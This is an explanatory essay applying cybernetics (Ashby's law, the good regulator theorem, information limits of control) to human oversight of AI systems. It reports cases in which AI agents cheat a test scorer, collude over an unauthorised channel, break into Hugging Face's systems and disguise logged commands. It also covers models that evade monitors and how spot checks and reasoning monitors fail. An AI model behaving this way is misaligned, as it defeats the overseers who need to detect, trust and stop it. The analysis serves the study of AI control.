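Ashby's example of a personnel manager illustrates the uses and limits of spot checks. The directors of a firm appoint one manager, who then selects hundreds of employees. If the manager has poor judgement, the directors have amplified their mistake. But repeated mistakes are easy to find. If one recruit in ten is unsuitable, directors who look closely at thirty of them have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one recruit in a thousand is unsuitable, the chance is only 3 per cent. Spot checks can therefore reveal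 a monitor that often makes mistakes, but they are a poor defence against one whose failures are rare and disastrous.

A monitor can also be simple enough that people can be sure how it works. A fuse cuts off the current whatever caused the surge, and an electrician can test a few from each batch, so nobody needs a second machine to watch the fuse. But something this simple can only distinguish too much current from an acceptable amount. A monitor that has to tell helpful advice from subtly harmful advice can't be nearly so simple.

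People may be unable to do the final check on very capable AI systems. If only years of research could show whether advice was harmful, people would have to rely on another machine's assessment. Extra machines help when they make different mistakes. If one monitor misses 100 of 10,000 harmful acts, a copy of it will miss the same 100. If the monitors share an aim that people would reject, they add nothing to people's variety and increase the number of disturbances. If only an equally capable system can control a capable system, people will have to control the whole group of systems, which can do more than any one system.

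### When the disturbance anticipates the response

An intelligent opponent, unlike frost, might wait for a night when the heater is broken. Ashby leaves this possibility out for most of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He calls the disturbance a player but gives it no goal, and it chooses its rows arbitrarily. He discusses regulators that compete with one another only near the end of his chapter on error-controlled regulators, using the examples of chess and a predator attacking its prey. There he observes that his outcome table is identical to the pay-off matrix of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. He jokes that the two subjects together are the foundations of a theory of "How to get your Own Way", but he leaves the relationship for others to develop.

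Some of the theory also applies to opponents. If a regulator has an acceptable response to every disturbance and always sees the disturbance in time, it doesn't matter whether chance or an enemy chose it. Engineers use the same idea in robust control, which Perrier describes as aiming to keep a system working despite any disturbance within known bounds. A bridge that can carry a 40-tonne lorry is safe whether the drivers are careless or malicious, as long as no lorry weighs more. Perrier turns to game theory for adversarial cases, where the bounds are not enough.

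Averages are much less reliable against an opponent, who can favour the behaviours that people miss. Suppose the 1 per cent miss rate in the switch example comes from ten behaviours that people never recognise. If those ten come to make up half of the harmful acts, 5,000 in 10,000 get through instead of 100.

Mechanical adjustment can produce this shift, even if the system doesn't understand its overseers. Wiener, whom *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* discusses at length, thought that a demon that adapts like a game player is more dangerous than one that lashes out at random. A machine can learn to beat its designer at a game if the legal moves are known, a clear rule scores them, and the machine can adjust its play to score higher. Training an AI system can meet these conditions. If the score falls whenever a reviewer notices a mistake, the system can raise it either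 by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that reviewers are less likely to notice.

An opponent can also choose each move based on the responses so far, which greatly increases the number of rows. Suppose that in each of three rounds, the AI system chooses one of three moves and people then choose one of two replies. If the system ignores the replies, it can follow 3³ = 27 sequences. If it takes them into account, its plan must specify an opening move, a move for each of the two possible first replies, and a move for each of the four possible pairs of replies. These seven choices allow 3⁷ = 2,187 plans.

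Stopping the system in the first round would deal with all 2,187 plans at once. But an agent that can't reach its goal while it is off has a reason to prevent people from stopping it. People can measure k for an ordinary disturbance, such as the weather, and then rely on that value, but an opponent may try to change it.

In Ashby's game, the regulator also has the advantage of moving last, but a goalkeeper facing a penalty often has to dive before seeing where the ball will go. If the goalkeeper always dives left, a kicker who knows this will shoot right and score every time. A goalkeeper who picks a side at random, and saves every shot on that side, will stop half of all shots. Randomness in the responses can therefore help against an opponent who is trying to predict them, although in the entropy form of Ashby's law it can only weaken regulation.

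People who can check only a tenth of what an AI system does might choose that tenth at random. If a harmful plan needs twenty separate acts, the chance that the checks miss all of them is about 12 per cent. If the plan needs only one act, the chance of missing it is 90 per cent. Random checks are therefore most useful when other measures, such as narrow permissions, prevent any single act from doing serious damage.

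*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* criticises writers who imagine a machine that foresees every human move, adapts without limit and cannot be understood. Nothing could stop such a machine, so research into stopping it would be pointless. The criticism is fair, since any actual system has limited options and incomplete knowledge of its overseers. But people have to identify those limits before they can rely on them, and this may be hardest with the most capable systems.

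Having goals can also make an opponent easier to control, because it has something to lose. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units of something it values from a harmful act if nobody noticed, and lose 200 if someone did. If people notice one such act in ten, the agent's expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so it does better not to act. Checks that would miss nine harmful acts out of ten can therefore prevent all of them, whereas no check can deter frost, which has no goals. Deterrence works only if the agent knows about the checks and expects the penalty, and if people know what it values. Even then, if the harmful act would bring 1,000 units, the expected gain is 880, and the same checks no longer deter the agent.

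## Must the controller also contain a model of the AI?

People can deter an AI system only if they know what it values, and most other ways of controlling a system also depend on knowing something about it. Ashby's law doesn't specify what they have to know, but the title of Conant and Ashby's later paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), does. People often confuse this claim with Ashby's law, but it is stronger. If it is true of AI, overseers need a model of the system as well as enough responses to it, and they need to know how detailed that model has to be.

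### What the 1970 theorem proves

Designers of complex regulators, such as those for air traffic around an airport, had treated modelling as one method among several. Conant and Ashby argued that their theorem changed modelling "from optional to compulsory". They also thought the theorem gave neurology a theoretical basis, because a brain that regulates efficiently would have to model its surroundings.

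The theorem concerns a system whose state S varies with fixed probabilities, a regulator that gives a response R to each state, and an outcome E that depends on both. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(E), as low as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulators always give the same response to the same state.

The proof first shows that, in any one state, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state its responses sometimes lead to outcome a and sometimes to b. If a makes up 60 per cent of all outcomes and b 40 per cent, this state might contribute 10 percentage points to each. Always choosing a in this state would change the shares to 70 and 30 per cent and lower the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Because an optimal regulator's responses in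 each state all lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcomes, which leaves a fixed rule.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because this rule maps each state of the system to a response. Some optimal regulators aren't models in this sense because they have no fixed rule. For example, if a gas fire and an electric fire warm a room equally well, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them is still optimal. Conant and Ashby accept this and describe such regulators as "unnecessarily complex".

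A fixed rule is also much less than most people mean by a model, since it may give the same response in every state. In Ashby's table of five disturbances, a regulator that always responds with γ holds the outcome at a if the fifth disturbance never occurs. This regulator is optimal and follows a fixed rule, so it is a model in the theorem's sense, even though its responses carry no information about the disturbances.

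An optimal regulator also need not produce good outcomes, because Conant and Ashby's theorem defines success as minimal outcome entropy. They begin with a set of good outcomes, and give the example of a hunter whose shots should hit a pheasant whatever the wind and the angle of flight. Under the theorem's definition, however, a hunter who misses every bird is as successful as one who hits every bird, since both have an outcome entropy of zero.

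By 2024 the paper had more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). Some readers have found it hard to tell what it proves. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck because the paper uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't clearly state the theorem's assumptions and conclusion. He offered his own guess at the theorem's core. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the proof doesn't fully support the title, because it covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex.

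### When a regulator has to keep a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a post on an AI safety research forum, John Wentworth also objects that the proof lets the regulator's response depend directly on the system's state, and so assumes that the regulator sees that state perfectly. A regulator that merely copied what it saw would count as a model. He asks instead when a regulator must work out the state from incomplete evidence and keep the result.

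In his answer, information arrives in two stages. Suppose a doctor examines a patient in the morning and leaves a short note for a colleague, who will make a decision in the evening. If the only possible decision is whether to give an antibiotic, the note can be a single word. But if the colleague might face any of a hundred decisions, and the doctor doesn't know which, the note has to include whatever could matter to any of them.

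Wentworth proves that the regulator must keep a model under four conditions:

1. It makes the best possible decisions, meaning those with the highest expected utility (the average value of the results, weighted by their probabilities).
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to store some of the earlier information until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
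4. The later information can set many different tasks. Whenever two sets of earlier observations support different probabilities for the system's state, there is at least one task for which the best response differs.

Under these conditions, the stored information is equivalent to the probabilities that the earlier observations support. If two mornings' examinations justify the same probability for every diagnosis, the best evening decisions are also the same, so two different notes would waste space. If the probabilities differ, some evening decision depends on the difference, so identical notes would sometimes lead to a mistake. The shortest adequate note therefore records only the probability of each diagnosis.

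The fourth condition is hard to meet. If the colleague can face only ten decisions, each between two treatments, the doctor can always record the best choices in ten bits, which can't distinguish every possible set of probabilities. One reader made a similar objection when discussing how the result applies to neural networks, the trainable programs behind most current AI. A network's training data may not be varied enough to make every difference matter, and the network would then store only what had mattered so far.

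Another reader in the same discussion argued that the stored information isn't a complete model by itself, because different systems can lead to the same stored contents. The contents determine the probabilities only in combination with the regulator's strategy for using them, so the model belongs to the regulator as a whole. Another objected that low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and someone replied that Conant and Ashby had said openly that they were measuring regularity. Wentworth's version avoids this problem by using expected utility, but he wasn't sure whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge also worked for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

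The discussion of *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* also covered whether the results are interesting. A student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, asked a teacher about the internal model principle, a related result in control theory, and the teacher called it trivial. *The Internal Model Principle* gives the usual statement, that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but warns that every word of it needs a footnote.

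Virgo and colleagues proved in 2025 that every good regulator has a model, but they changed what "having a model" means. They call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable situations that it and its environment never leave once inside. Such a regulator has a model in the sense that an observer can treat each of its internal states as a belief about the environment.

For example, suppose a thermostat switches a heater on at 18°C and off at 20°C, and the room warms by a degree a minute with the heater on and cools by a degree a minute with it off. The temperature then stays between 18 and 20°C, and each reading is 18 or 19 while the heater is on and 19 or 20 while it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 19 or 20°C. These beliefs change correctly with each new reading, although they leave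 out some of its detail.

Virgo and colleagues show that an interpretation of this kind exists for every good regulator, but that it may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can credit it only with the unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Because the theorem covers both, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The theorem doesn't set a minimum for how much a controller must know to control an AI system, because some good regulators may be more like the doorstop than the detective.

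### How much feedback can add

The result on feedback control that Yampolskiy quotes does set a minimum, though it measures information and doesn't mention models. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared a device that acts without looking at a system (open-loop control) with one that observes it first (closed-loop, or feedback, control). Let X be the system's initial state and C the action of the device, which is a regulator in Ashby's sense. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that the action carries about the state. The bound is

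ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy with feedback, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any single action can achieve without it.

In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has 1 bit of entropy. The device can leave the state alone or flip it. If it acts without measuring the state, the two states remain equally likely, so ΔH(open) is zero. If it measures the state perfectly, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes the whole bit. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The system then ends in state 0 nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so feedback has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as much as the sensor supplied.

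If the device also had a reset button that turned both states into 0, it could remove the whole bit without a sensor. The reset is a many-to-one response, and ΔH(open) has the same role as the term for repeated outcomes in Ashby's law. When a response can turn at most k disturbances into the same outcome, ΔH(open) is log₂ k. Later writers sometimes drop this term too. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes the reduction in entropy as bounded by the mutual information alone, which would make the reset button impossible.

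In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd explain that ΔH(open) must be the largest reduction over all possible starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Repair A clears faults 1 and 2, repair B clears faults 3 and 4, and neither affects the other two. Always using repair A leaves 1.5 bits, so acting blindly removes only half a bit. Knowing which pair the fault belongs to takes one bit of information and makes it possible to clear every fault, which removes all 2 bits, 1.5 more than acting blindly. This doesn't violate the bound, because repair A would remove a whole bit if faults 1 and 2 were equally likely and the only ones possible. ΔH(open) is therefore 1 bit, and adding the one bit of information gives a bound of 2 bits.

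The engineer in this example never finds out which fault the machine had. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper also relates the precision of a measurement to the precision of control. Suppose a temperature could be anywhere in a range of 16 degrees, and the only available actions raise or lower it by a chosen amount. To bring the temperature within a band 2 degrees wide, the device has to measure which eighth of the range the temperature is in, which takes 3 bits. A band 1 degree wide takes 4 bits, and each further halving takes one more.

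### What an overseer has to know

An overseer needs to know only those facts about an AI system that change which response is right. Suppose a programmer supervises a system that edits a company's software, and the programmer can only accept or reject each edit. Each decision takes 1 bit, as does the choice between running and stopping a system. The programmer doesn't have to predict the wording of an edit or know how the system produced it.

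A simple decision may still take a great deal of work, however. A building inspector's verdict is only "safe" or "unsafe", but reaching it can require detailed calculations about every beam. These theorems measure how much information a decision carries or a regulator stores, not how much calculation the decision requires. If harmful edits differ from harmless ones only in how they interact with the rest of the software, the programmer may need a detailed model of the software to tell them apart. A coarse goal reduces what the overseer has to conclude, but it makes the investigation easier only if there are simple signs to look for.

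Wentworth's conditions matter most when one group tests a system and others later decide how to use it. The test report is like the doctor's note. Suppose two AI systems each pass 95 tests out of 100, but one fails at arithmetic and the other reveals confidential records. An accountant and a hospital should choose differently between them, and a report that gave only the score would not help either of them choose. A report needs more detail when more varied decisions depend on it, so a system that does one narrow job can have a much shorter report than one people will use for almost anything.

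A model also goes out of date. Conant and Ashby note that if the probabilities of a system's states change slowly, the best regulator has to change with them. Touchette and Lloyd give a more exact result for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow rapidly. If uncertainty about such a system doubles at every step, a controller must gain at least 1 bit of information per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. AI systems needn't be chaotic in this sense, but developers retrain them and give them new tools, so an overseer who relies on tests done before those changes may have the wrong rule for the current system.

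Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of what the system will do. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, this text is a sensor. Suppose half of a system's proposed actions are harmful. If the text correctly indicates whether an action is harmful 90 per cent of the time, for harmful and harmless actions alike, it supplies 0.53 bits about each action. At 75 per cent it supplies 0.19 bits. At 50 per cent it supplies none, even if it is long and convincing.

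Stated reasoning that always made harmful actions look useful and useful ones look harmful would supply a full bit, as long as overseers knew to reverse it. If they took it at face value, they would approve every harmful action and block every useful one. This mistake would not show up in Touchette and Lloyd's bound or in Ashby's. Overseers therefore need a model of how the stated reasoning relates to behaviour, which they can build only by checking the reasoning against other evidence, such as records of what the system did. That relationship may also differ between systems.

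Overseers can still use an unreliable signal if they know how unreliable it is. In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller corrects a quantity using a noisy measurement. If the measurement errors are typically as large as the deviations, applying the full correction gains nothing, because it replaces each deviation with an error of the same typical size. Applying half the correction halves the average squared deviation. Similarly, a company might run fewer checks on an AI system when its reasoning is reassuring, but not stop checking altogether.

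Stated reasoning is especially useful because it can come before the action. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin senses the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. A reflex that starts only after the blood cools is just a backup. If overseers can't trust a system's reasoning and have no other early sign, they also have to wait for errors.

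However, unreliable reasoning reduces only the information term in Touchette and Lloyd's bound. Responses that don't depend on information about the system, such as closing network connections or restoring backups, work as well as before. A company can restore deleted records from a backup whatever reason the system gave for deleting them.

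## Is human oversight of AI running short of capacity?

Ashby's law predicts that more faults will get through if AI systems produce more work that needs individual attention and the people overseeing them can handle no more of it than before. People can avoid this by using responses that work against many faults at once, by accepting a wider range of outcomes, or by adding machines. In 2026, researchers and AI companies published evidence on all of these.

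Oversight can fall short for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| What is short | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | No available action would work, even if people knew everything in time | New tools or powers |
| Information | An action would work, but people can't tell when to use it | Better tests and monitoring |
| Time | The signs exist, but people can't examine them before the harm happens | More reviewers or less work to review |
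| Judgement or will | People have the signs, the time and an action that works, but don't use it | Clearer rules or different incentives |

Any of these shortages reduces effective variety, the range of responses a system will actually make. Ashby's inequality covers a lack of responses or information, and also a lack of time if one counts the bits a person can take in per hour. It doesn't cover a lack of judgement or will, because Ashby assumes the regulator always tries to hit the target.

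### Code review at a software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other programmers normally review before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026.

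The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
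| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, so the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65. That is roughly what 1.5 times as many reviewers would produce working at the same rate. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. On the same scale as the earlier counts, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

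A reviewer may read a code change carefully and approve it without comment. But if the reviewer would have approved it whatever it contained, the approval carries no information about the code, and by Ashby's measure the reviewer has regulated nothing.

The reviewers could still read the code, reject a change or ask for a new version, but they were short of time. Before the increase, one in ten pull requests with a written human comment took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. This threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more changes were merged without a written human comment.

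The usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same margin.

These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but they don't show that the missing human review was unnecessary. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so it would stay high if they approved everything. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and the study ends in the month when the company reached its target, so it leaves out faults that take a year to appear. Rare faults would also have no noticeable effect on the revert rate. If one in 10,000 of the roughly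 59,000 pull requests labelled as AI-written contained a disastrous fault, there would be about six in the data.

Even if quality did hold up, more than one explanation is consistent with Ashby's law. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, in which case the company had successfully added machines to the regulator. Or most changes may never have needed individual attention, so a quick approval was enough for nearly all of them. The company could test which is right by having experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of the changes that no person had checked.

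He and colleagues chose an unusually favourable company, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, so other firms may see less growth in output and less pressure on reviewers. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, most of which is now review. Even if the writing took no time, the review would still take two hours.

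AI systems can also work for longer before anyone checks them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks. A person who checks only the finished result of such a task may have to read two working days' output at once.

### The Hugging Face incident

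In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and was running them "under reduced safeguards" so that the results would reflect their full abilities.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's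 automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, also from August 2026, gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test and advise that it need not stop |
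| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, and responders begin stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
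| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face said it had contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). For example, it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials, which works no matter who has them. The attacker's identity mattered more to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source.

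OpenAI had a response that would have worked and enough time to use it. It could have stopped the test in June, as it did in July, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in. The responders had much of the information they needed, including that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route into the network, but they judged that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, and the June alert was one it saw but didn't act on.

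The decision may have seemed reasonable at the time. Agents assigned to attack software will set off security alerts even when they are doing what the test requires, so responders had some reason to expect alarming activity. But alerts are less useful when responders can't tell a normal test from a dangerous one.

Information also did not spread within the company. After the July outage, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. Different employees had noticed parts of the problem. The company as a whole, viewed as a single regulator, had received more information than its decisions reflected.

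OpenAI also had safeguards that it was not using in these tests. It monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly for the models its staff used for coding. It also offers customers an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. In early experiments after the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tried it on. These safeguards were part of OpenAI's intrinsic variety, as Chin and colleagues use the term, but they added nothing to its effective variety because they weren't running where the attack began.

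OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents had written openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI revised the monitoring after studying this attack, so detecting the same attack is an easy test. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which nobody did in June.

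A new rule at OpenAI addresses that problem. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff therefore no longer have to understand what the agents are doing before they stop them. The rule may create a shortage of time instead. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and its monitors wrongly flagged one in a thousand, checking the 20 false alarms at half an hour each would take ten hours of staff time, and staff would have to pause useful work whenever they couldn't check an alarm in time.

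The investigation afterwards was also short of time. The agents had posted a message or file about every six seconds for five days. Spending ten seconds on each would take one person 194 hours. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in which three people working eight hours a day could do only 144 hours of work. They also had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

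Some of the records were also unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the changes that they found were small. Still, investigators who rely on a log need to know whether the system they are studying can alter it, and they won't necessarily find out by spending more hours reading.

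### Repairing one fault or stopping everything

OpenAI first tried specific repairs. On 5 and 6 July it fixed the weaknesses it had found, and on 7 July it restarted the tests. The next day, agents reached the internet by a different route. Each repair dealt with one kind of disturbance, but there were others OpenAI had not discovered.

On 20 July OpenAI took broader measures. Responders still removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages, but the company also blocked the test from running and initially cut off all outgoing network access for this kind of research. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models involved. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack, along with the models derived from it. These measures worked like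 a single switch that stops a thousand harmful behaviours at once, because nobody had to list the remaining weaknesses first.

On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found and shut down another version of the model that was still running with little traffic. The staff had the right response, but even a complete shutdown requires knowing everywhere the model is running.

The model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The stop disrupted research, but the company reports no effect on its products. Because the stop covered everything, it also interrupted some of the work of oversight, including tests that OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. Staff did not automatically restart even the lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

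Stopping a model that brings in most of a company's revenue would be a harder decision. The company would lose that revenue while its competitors carried on, so it might be unwilling to stop the model even if it could. The Next Web also reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, with a way to verify that everyone complied. Such an agreement would make companies more willing to stop, because each would lose less if its competitors had to stop too. It would add little if the difficulty was recognising when to stop.

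### Machines that find fixes and faults

A company short of reviewers or researchers can use AI systems to do some of their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests automated research on ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (users getting a model to ignore its restrictions). The automated researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault while preserving most of the model's general ability.

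The best automated methods significantly reduced the faults. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and did worse. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

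However, the human researchers had only one attempt to produce their methods, and the comparison is with the best of the automated methods. The comparison doesn't show what the same people would have achieved with several weeks and the chance to learn from failed attempts. This may not matter much to an organisation short of research time, since a machine that finds a good method sooner is useful even if people would have found it eventually.

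Researchers could already measure all ten faults with public tests. The automated researchers could therefore check whether a method had worked, much as Ashby's homeostat could detect whether its needles were in the right position. The experiment is evidence that machines can supply responses to known faults. It is much weaker evidence that they can discover faults for which nobody has a test, where the shortage is of information.

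*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) focuses on the danger that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, will look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then believe a model was safe when it wasn't. The paper sets aside cases where an AI sabotages its research, or where people and machines find no solution and know that they have failed. It argues that alignment research includes important tasks without clear standards of success, and that people find many of these tasks hard to supervise.

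This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its importance depends on how many such tasks there are. Automated research can deal with the important faults one after another if nearly all of them turn out to be measurable. But if a few are not, repeated success on the measurable ones could make developers more confident without making the others less likely.

Adding reviewers helps less when they notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a human paired with an AI. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI system therefore left the panel almost as varied as before.

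Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms. The first AI reviewer may therefore add more than the second or third. If the software company's AI reviewers overlap as much on code as these did on scientific papers, a count of its automated reviews would overstate the variety they add.

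### Reading a model's reasoning

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set out to monitor the written reasoning of every model it connects to tools. One of its next models, GPT-6 Astra, made this harder. In the document it published with Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, 2026).

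The system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decrease in how much incriminating information the model's reasoning contains about its misbehaviour. A monitor could read every word of the reasoning and still miss misbehaviour that it doesn't mention. This is a shortage of information, so faster monitors of the same kind, or more of them, would not fix it.

OpenAI's safety overview of Astra adds that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6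 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

A model can therefore behave better and still be harder to oversee. Suppose an older model breaks a rule 100 times in a million tasks. If its monitors miss 10 per cent of the violations, 10 get through. If a new model breaks a rule 50 times in as many tasks but its monitors miss 30 per cent, 15 get through. If they miss 15 per cent, seven or eight do. OpenAI found that Astra commits fewer violations, but whether fewer get through also depends on the share its monitors miss. To measure that share, OpenAI would need evidence of violations from a source other than the model's reasoning, such as records of its actions that the model cannot alter.

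## What did Hobbes mean by power, and how does that recast the law?

A company that hesitates to switch off its most profitable AI model has a response available, but its investors, customers and competitors affect whether it will use it. Ashby's law leaves out this kind of power, because his regulator always obeys its controller and has nothing of its own to lose. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) defined power broadly enough to include money, friends and reputation. His theory of government also explains how one ruler can control millions of people who, between them, can do far more things than the ruler can.

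### Power as present means

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England, to argue that people can live in peace only under a single sovereign authority. In Chapter 10, he defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good".

On this definition, power depends on a goal, because a means is always a means to something. A prisoner who wants to leave through a particular door has more power with the key to that door than with a hundred keys to other doors, though the hundred keys give him more variety. The good is only "apparent", so a person can have the power to get something that turns out harmful. The means must also be present, so an inheritance due next year is little use to someone who needs a lawyer today.

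Hobbes divides power into two kinds. Natural power is an unusual degree of some ability of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental power consists of things that people acquire through natural power or luck and use to acquire more, such as riches, reputation and friends. He compares its growth to the motion of a heavy body, which moves faster the further it falls. A comparison of present means can therefore go out of date quickly. If one firm has a tenth of its rival's capital but grows by 50 per cent a year while the rival grows by 5, it will overtake the rival in about six and a half years.

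Much of this power exists only because other people recognise it. A reputation for power attracts followers who need protection. Riches bring a generous man friends and servants, but they expose a miserly one to envy. Hobbes calls the sciences "small Power" because few people understand them well enough to recognise a scientist's ability. An able general is worth much more in war than in peace because people need him more. His variety is the same in both, since he knows how to give the same orders.

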